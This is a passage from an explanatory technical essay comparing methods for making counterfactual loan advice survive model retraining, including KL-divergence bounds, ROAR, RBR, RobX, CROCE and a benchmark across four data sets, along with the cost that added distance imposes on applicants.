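Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, assume that the lender doesn't settle on a single set of weights. It works with a probability distribution over possible weights, the posterior, and averages their predictions. New data change the posterior. They measure the size of this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old posterior to the new one, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they move apart. If p is the averaged probability of acceptance at x′ before the update, they prove that afterwards it is at least

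p − 2√(KL/2).

The proof uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to any one event. No prediction is above 1, so the averaged prediction can change by at most twice this distance. Pinsker's inequality shows that the distance is at most √(KL/2).

The factor of 2 is unnecessary. The average of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1 can't change by more than the total variation distance, so p − √(KL/2) is also a valid lower bound. For a counterfactual that starts at 95%, the published bound guarantees a probability of at least 50% if the divergence is at most 0.10125, while the tighter bound allows up to 0.405. The paper's limit on the divergence is also only sufficient, though the paper calls it necessary, since a counterfactual may well survive a larger update.

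Even the tighter limit permits only tiny updates. For a model with 1,000 weights that have independent normal posteriors, the divergence passes 0.405 if an update shifts each one's mean by about 3% of its standard deviation without changing the spread. In the main experiments, Duell and Fan added 1% of the training data at a time, adjusted only the network's last layer, and used a learning rate of 0.00001. All the divergences in their example table were below 0.0005. They acknowledge that the bound is only meaningful if the learning rate is small.

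The method also favours counterfactuals on which the plausible models agree, and a second theorem shows that the variance of the predictions can grow by at most 6√(KL/2). The variance of a number between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25, so this limit adds no information once the KL divergence is above about 0.0035.

Nobody knows the new posterior when the lender gives its advice, so the lender can't quote the bound in a letter to the applicant. But it could commit to measuring the divergence before each update and holding back any update that exceeds the limit. The certificate would then restrict the lender's updates, which is a stronger promise than a forecast of what they will probably be.

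### If the person misses the target

All these certificates assume the applicant reaches x′ exactly. The error of missing x′ is easier to deal with in one respect, because the lender already has the model it needs to test.

Jiang and colleagues suggest reversing their method by fixing the network's weights and making the input an interval. The lowest possible score would then show whether the model accepts every near miss in that interval, but they leave this for future work. A lender could also use the sampling argument from APΔS. If it draws 1,378 near misses at random and the model accepts them all, the lender can be 99.9% confident that the model accepts at least 99.5% of such misses. This holds for any model, but only for errors like those drawn, so the lender would need realistic data on how people miss their targets, perhaps from past applicants who came back.

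Researchers have studied both versions of the problem that the linear formulas describe. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2023) takes a probabilistic approach and addresses the trade-off between the effort advice requires and its robustness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Amir-Hossein Karimi and Bernhard Schölkopf, 2022) considers adversarial errors when features causally affect one another.

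Causal effects matter because missing the target for one feature can cause someone to miss the target for another. In the first loan example, the score was 3 × income − 4 × debt − 2, with income and debt in tens of thousands of euros. With a margin of €1,000, the lender told the applicant to aim for an income of €23,000 and a debt of €11,000, which gives a score of 0.5. If her income turns out €1,200 too low, her score falls by 0.36 and she still gets the loan. But if she borrows half of the missing amount to pay her bills, her debt is also €600 too high. This lowers her score by another 0.24, to −0.1, and the lender rejects her.

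The lender can account for this in the linear formula by replacing each weight with the total effect of a change in that feature. Each unit of missing income now lowers the score by 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 points, while a unit of extra debt still lowers it by 4. The length of the weight vector rises from 5 to √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. A margin of €1,000 therefore protects her against initial errors of only about €780. To cover errors of €1,000, the lender would have to place the target about €1,280 past the boundary.

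## Which methods survive real retraining, and at what cost?

Ordinary retraining often falls outside what these certificates cover, and even a tiny update can invalidate counterfactuals. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) computed counterfactuals for a German credit model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, then retrained the model with one record left out. About 27% of the counterfactuals from two methods that look for the closest one stopped working.

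Several methods are designed to prevent this without proving much about future models. They move the counterfactual farther from the boundary, or into a region where predictions are likely to stay the same. In a benchmark from September 2026, the most reliable methods kept more than 90% of counterfactuals valid under every kind of retraining tested. Even in their milder settings, these methods required changes 1.4 to 3 times as large as a standard search for a close counterfactual did.

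### Planning for the worst nearby model

ROAR (Robust Algorithmic Recourse), which Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced, looks for the target x′ that minimises

(largest loss at x′ under any permitted change to the weights) + λ × cost(x, x′).

The loss is high when the changed model is likely to reject x′. The cost measures how far the person has to move from x, and λ sets its weight.

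The search starts at the person's own profile. It repeatedly finds the permitted weight change that is worst for the current x′, then moves x′ slightly in the direction that most improves the total under that changed model. It stops when the total no longer improves.

When the search reaches the closest counterfactual, an income of €22,400 with a debt of €11,800, the lender's formula, 3 × income − 4 × debt − 2, gives a score of zero. If the weights can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1, the worst change turns them into about 2.91 and −4.05, and the score falls to −0.25. The next step therefore raises the income target and lowers the debt target. However, the search objective doesn't force x′ across the boundary. If λ is too high, the search returns a target that requires little change but that the lender would reject.

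For a linear model, the worst change has a simple formula. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that ROAR needs a way to compute this change, and that for other models a gradient search may find one that is only locally the worst. Upadhyay and her co-authors avoid this problem for neural networks by using LIME to fit a linear model around the applicant and running ROAR on that model, so the search never checks its target against the network itself. On German credit data, the current network accepted only 78% of ROAR's targets.

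To test ROAR, they retrained models on data that had really changed: a corrected version of the German credit records, small-business loans from later years, and students at a different school. For logistic regression, with cost measured as the sum of the changes, the results were:

| New data | Standard search: cost | Still valid | ROAR: cost | Still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
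| Later business loans | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students at another school | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |

In the second row, ROAR beats the standard search on both cost and robustness only because that search did badly there. An exact method for linear models found targets at a cost of 1.50, though only 16% of them survived retraining. ROAR's cost was twice that.

Upadhyay and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the added cost, but it is too loose to be much use. At 95% confidence, one of its terms alone is about 1.2 times the greatest distance between any two possible profiles.

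Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Bayesian Recourse*, object to the reliance on LIME. Its linear model can differ noticeably between similar applicants, or between two runs for the same applicant, and a target that is robust for the linear model may not be robust for the network. Their own method, RBR, imagines changes to the data instead of the weights. (*Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) draws the same distinction between the two methods.)

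To find the part of the boundary closest to the applicant, RBR draws lines from her profile to the nearest accepted profiles in the training data and keeps the closest point where a line crosses the boundary. It then picks random points around that crossing, 200 in the experiments, and labels them with the current model. It centres a small bell curve on each point. Together the curves give one density for acceptances and one for rejections, and a good target has a low ratio of rejection density to acceptance density.

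To allow for new data, RBR lets each curve shift and stretch by a limited amount, in whatever way is worst for the target. It returns whichever target within a set distance has the lowest worst-case ratio. Because the limit applies to each curve separately, RBR can find the worst case by solving one small problem per curve, each with two unknowns regardless of the number of features.

Suppose there is one rejected point at a debt of €11,000, one accepted point at €9,000, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of €1,000. At a debt of €8,500, the rejection density is 5% of the acceptance density. If both curves can shift by €500, that ratio rises to 22% in the worst case. At €8,000, the worst case is 14%, so RBR ranks this target above €8,500 if it is within the distance limit.

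Nguyen and colleagues tested each target on 100 networks retrained with some of the new data. At a given cost, RBR's targets survived about as often as ROAR's, or more often.

### Looking for a stable region

RobX, the method that Dutta and colleagues propose, tests how much the current model's predictions vary near a target. It draws 1,000 random points around the target and computes

stability = mean prediction − standard deviation of the predictions.

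If all the nearby predictions are 0.80, stability is 0.80. If half are 0.99 and half are 0.61, the mean is still 0.80 but the standard deviation is 0.19, so stability is 0.61. Unlike the Stability measure of Hamman and colleagues, this measure needs no limit on how steeply the model's predictions can change, so it suits decision trees, whose predictions jump.

RobX takes a counterfactual from any other method and checks whether its stability reaches a threshold τ. If it doesn't, RobX finds the nearest training examples that pass and moves the counterfactual towards each of them in steps until it passes. It then returns the resulting point closest to the applicant. The published rule covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step, so the steps shrink. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022), which had to rebuild RobX because there was no public code, treats this as a probable misprint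 and uses evenly spaced steps instead.

There is a probability bound for RobX, but it rests on two assumptions about future models: their average prediction at a point exceeds its stability, and at training examples the standard deviation of their predictions is at most V. The chance that a stable training example loses its label is then at most

V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²).

With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, this is 20%. The bound applies to the training examples themselves, but RobX usually returns a point partway to one.

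Dutta and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They ran an ordinary search for a close counterfactual but required a higher predicted probability. They trained a model on half of the HELOC training data, retrained it on the other half, and measured cost as the sum of the changes. "Outliers" is the share of targets that look unlike real applicants, calculated from the average outlier score.

| Method | Still valid | Cost | Outliers |
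|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 50% | 29.5% | 0.21 | 32% |
| Probability above 70% | 92.2% | 0.59 | 51% |
| Probability above 75% | 98.9% | 1.13 | 66% |
| Probability above 80% | 100% | 2.11 | 85% |
| RobX | 100% | 1.52 | 5% |

RobX raises the cost sevenfold here, though they describe the increase as slight. Requiring a probability of 75% protects nearly as well for about three quarters of RobX's cost, but two thirds of the resulting targets are combinations of features that hardly any real applicant has, so it is doubtful that a person could reach them.

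*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) argues that in neural networks, moving a target further from the starting point doesn't reliably make it more likely to survive retraining. A linear model has one flat boundary, so once a target has crossed it, going further in the same direction always takes the target further from the boundary. A network can have another boundary further on. Suppose it accepts applicants with debts between €6,000 and €10,000 but rejects those with less, perhaps because people with little debt have a short credit history. For an applicant who owes €15,000, a target of €6,500 is further away than €9,000, but it is only €500 from a boundary instead of €1,000.

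In experiments on Taiwanese credit card data, one method's counterfactuals were an average distance of 2.65 away, and 72% failed when the network was retrained from different starting weights. Another method's counterfactuals were only 0.75 away, and 24% failed. Across six data sets, a linear regression on distance explained at most 17% of the variation in failure rates.

They recommend looking for points where the network is confident and its predictions change slowly. They base this on a theorem about retraining only the last layer. The less steep the earlier layers are around a point, the less this retraining can change the network's gradients there. Gradients indicate where the nearby boundary lies, but the theorem does not bound how often counterfactuals fail.

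Their method, stable neighbour search, starts from an existing counterfactual and looks within a set distance for the point x′ that maximises

∫₀¹ p(t x′) dt,

where p is the predicted probability of acceptance. This is the average prediction along the straight line from the zero profile to x′, which the search approximates with ten points. A high average means that the prediction is already high well before x′, so it isn't the result of a sudden jump at the end. The formula replaces a direct measure of steepness that would take too long to compute. But the line may run through regions far from x′, and a lender that shifts the zero point of its features could get a different recommendation.

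On HELOC, 61% of the closest Euclidean counterfactuals failed across 100 networks with new starting weights, but none failed after stable neighbour search. The average distance rose from 0.11 to 1.71, and Black and colleagues conclude that stability seems to require more than the minimum distance. Smoothness helps to choose between distant points, but it did not remove the need for distance.

### Consulting models that the lender might train

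RobX and stable neighbour search use only the current model, while CROCE and BetaRCE learn from a set of retrained models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) introduced CROCE in April.

The lender trains 40 models on random resamples of its data and records the average probability they give each training profile. It then trains a normalizing flow, a neural network that here estimates how common a profile is among those with a given average. To advise an applicant, CROCE searches for the smallest change that leads to a profile that is reasonably common for some average between γ and 1. The lender can choose a different γ for each applicant without retraining anything.

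CROCE describes γ as the minimum share of models that should agree, but the method compares γ with the average of the models' predicted probabilities. If ten models all give a profile a 70% chance of acceptance, the average is 70% and all ten accept it. If seven give it 100% and three give it 0%, the average is also 70%, but three of the ten reject it. The search also never checks whether the lender's current model accepts the target. In the experiments that model nearly always did, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

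On HELOC, Kostrzewa and colleagues tested the targets on networks trained only on records that the original network had not seen. Raising CROCE's γ from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the share of targets that survived from 92.9% to 97.7%, but also increased their distance by 48%. A strict version of RobX reached 96.8%. At γ = 0.8, CROCE came within a fraction of a percentage point of that, with targets about a quarter closer than RobX's.

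### One test for eight methods

Most of these results come from the methods' designers, and each group chose its own model changes. To make the methods comparable, Kostrzewa and Zięba generated one counterfactual per method for each applicant and tested them all on the same changed models.

They used four data sets: breast cancer diagnoses, diabetes tests, wine quality ratings and HELOC. For each, they trained five small neural networks from different starting weights, then created 25 variants of every network for each of eight kinds of change. That makes 1,000 changed models per data set, none of which a method could use to generate or tune its counterfactuals. The kinds of change differ considerably in how many ordinary predictions they flip:

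| Change | Predictions that flip |
|---|---|
| Resampling the training data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| Different network size | 4.69% |
| New starting weights | 4.57% |
| Flipping 1–10% of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Adding data | 2.18% |
| Deleting 1–10% of the data | 1.87% |
| Small random changes to the parameters | 0.95% |

APΔS and RNCE certify against small parameter changes, the kind that alter the model's behaviour least. This helps explain why survival for APΔS on the breast cancer data fell from the 94% mentioned earlier to 11% with new starting weights and 16% with a different network size, since its certificate covers neither change. A retrained network can agree with the old one on 95% of ordinary cases and still reject most counterfactuals, because counterfactuals tend to lie close to the decision boundary, while ordinary cases are spread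 out.

The next table gives the share of all requests with a counterfactual that was valid at first and stayed valid, averaged over the eight kinds of change. For the distance in the last column, Kostrzewa and Zięba divide each feature's change by its typical deviation from the feature's median, then average over all features.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC | Distance, HELOC |
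|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard search | 67.8% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| Nearest accepted training profile | 94.8% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| APΔS | 53.1% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 0.363 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 0.487 |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.6% | 90.8% | 67.8% | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.948 |
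| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.367 |

The best methods were also reliable under each kind of change separately. In every combination of data set and change, more than 91% of BetaRCE's initially valid counterfactuals stayed valid, as did at least 95% of RNCE's and at least 99.4% of those from each version of RobX.

On HELOC, 99% of RNCE's targets remained valid after retraining, compared with 83% of the nearest accepted profiles, though they were only about 10% further away. RNCE's certificate can't explain this success, because it covered parameter changes of only 0.005 and retraining moves parameters much further. RNCE may work because it selects robust training profiles. Kostrzewa and Zięba warn that another way of retraining could invalidate many of its targets.

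APΔS did much better on HELOC than on the breast cancer data, probably partly because of how the benchmark calibrated it. Kostrzewa and Zięba briefly updated each network on reserved data, measured how far its parameters moved, and had APΔS protect against changes of that size. The breast cancer data had only 57 reserved records, enough for eight training steps. With the optimiser they used, a parameter typically moves by at most about 0.001 per step, so the measured movement was less than 0.008. HELOC had enough reserved records for 104 steps, and the measured movement was about six times larger.

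Setting the limit high enough for full retraining did not work either. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how far apart independently trained networks were, which gave limits of 0.6 to 1.0. With these limits, APΔS found no counterfactual for anyone in a small trial on the two medical data sets.

### Advice that was wrong from the start

On the wine data, 93.1% of ROAR's valid counterfactuals survived the model changes, compared with 82.0% for pointing people to the nearest accepted profile. But ROAR's figure excludes every target that the current model already rejected.

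Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice. ROAR gives all of them a target, but the current model accepts only 728 of those targets. About 678 of these (93.1%) still work after a typical change, compared with 820 for the nearest accepted profile. The 93.1% figure ignores the 272 rejected targets, and leaving them out may also make the remaining cases easier, since targets that narrowly pass LIME's approximation but fail the real model are probably in places where any advice would be fragile.

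A lender could avoid sending out these 272 targets by running each one through its current model first. It would then have no advice for 27% of applicants, unless it used another method for them. So a robustness figure should be reported with coverage (the share of requests that get an answer) and base validity (the share of answers that the current model accepts). On the breast cancer data, APΔS had the opposite problem to ROAR, since its answers were all valid but it ran out of time on nearly 10% of requests.

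### How far the benchmark generalises

Scores also depend on settings and on what counts as retraining. When Kostrzewa and colleagues tested CROCE in April, they ran BetaRCE with the same target probability and confidence level as the September benchmark. Only 79% of BetaRCE's HELOC counterfactuals survived resampling in April, compared with 98% across all changes in September. One likely reason is that the April networks were trained on entirely different records, while the September networks were trained on resamples of the original data.

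RobX's results varied even more. In April, with logistic regression on HELOC, 43% of its counterfactuals stayed valid at the lowest threshold that worked for the current model, and 99.6% at the highest. The September benchmark set the balanced threshold at the median stability of accepted training profiles, a sensible rule that was not part of the original method. RBR had a fixed middle setting, so its low scores may partly reflect a tight limit on distance.

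None of the eight kinds of change includes a shift in the population. The added records came from the same source as the old ones, so the benchmark doesn't test what happens when a lender retrains after a recession. The older ROAR experiments did use later loans, and ordinary counterfactuals did worse there than in most of the September tests. A lender with several years of records could test this on its own data by generating advice from an old model and checking it against its later models.

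All four data sets are numeric tables with two possible outcomes, and the networks have only two layers of 32 units, so larger models may behave differently. Kostrzewa and Zięba left out decision-tree models, the kind RobX was designed for, because RNCE and APΔS work only on neural networks. They also did not test stable neighbour search or CROCE. They did not exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, or ask whether a person could finish the recommended changes before the next update.

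### Who pays for the distance

The added distance requires more change from every applicant, and nobody can tell in advance who will need it. On HELOC, the balanced version of RobX requires 2.2 times as much change as the standard search. On average, the closer target would have been enough for 52 out of 100 applicants, who gain nothing from the extra work. The other 48 get a loan they would otherwise have missed.

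Some of the distance gives no protection that the benchmark could detect. RobX's strict setting increases the distance by 43% on HELOC (from 0.959 to 1.367) and by 71% on the diabetes data, though the balanced setting had already kept practically every counterfactual valid on both. The strict setting might help against larger model changes than those tested, but a lender that chooses it to be safe is asking applicants to change more.

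A target can also be too far away to be useful. The borrower in the earlier example would reduce her debt by at most €3,000, so a target that required €4,000 wouldn't get her a loan even if it survived every update, yet the benchmark would count it as a success. A lender that wants to help as many people as possible should therefore prefer the closest target that survives the kind of updates it carries out. If it only fine-tunes its model, APΔS may be enough. On HELOC and the wine data, APΔS's targets were closer than those of the standard search, and about 95% survived. If the lender retrains from scratch, BetaRCE may be a better compromise than RobX. On the wine data, 97% of BetaRCE's targets stayed valid, and they were two thirds as far away as RobX's.

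The lender could also keep a record of its advice and accept anyone who follows it, even if the new model would reject them. Dutta and colleagues consider this but object that storing all past counterfactuals could take a lot of space, and that two nearly identical applicants could get different decisions because only one had received advice.

The storage objection seems minor for a lender, since one target per rejected applicant takes little space compared with the files it already keeps. The fairness objection is more serious, but only one of the two applicants made an effort because the lender told her it would be enough. Rejecting her also seems unfair, and Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical that the lender can honour its advice.

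Such a promise would give the lender a reason to update its model carefully, because it would lose money on any borrower whom the new model correctly classifies as a bad risk. Those losses could be substantial after a large economic change, and Dutta and colleagues agree that old advice need not stay valid through a drastic change in the model. The lender could limit its exposure by guaranteeing each target for, say, a year. The borrower could then aim for the closest target that passes today, plus whatever margin she wants for her own mistakes.
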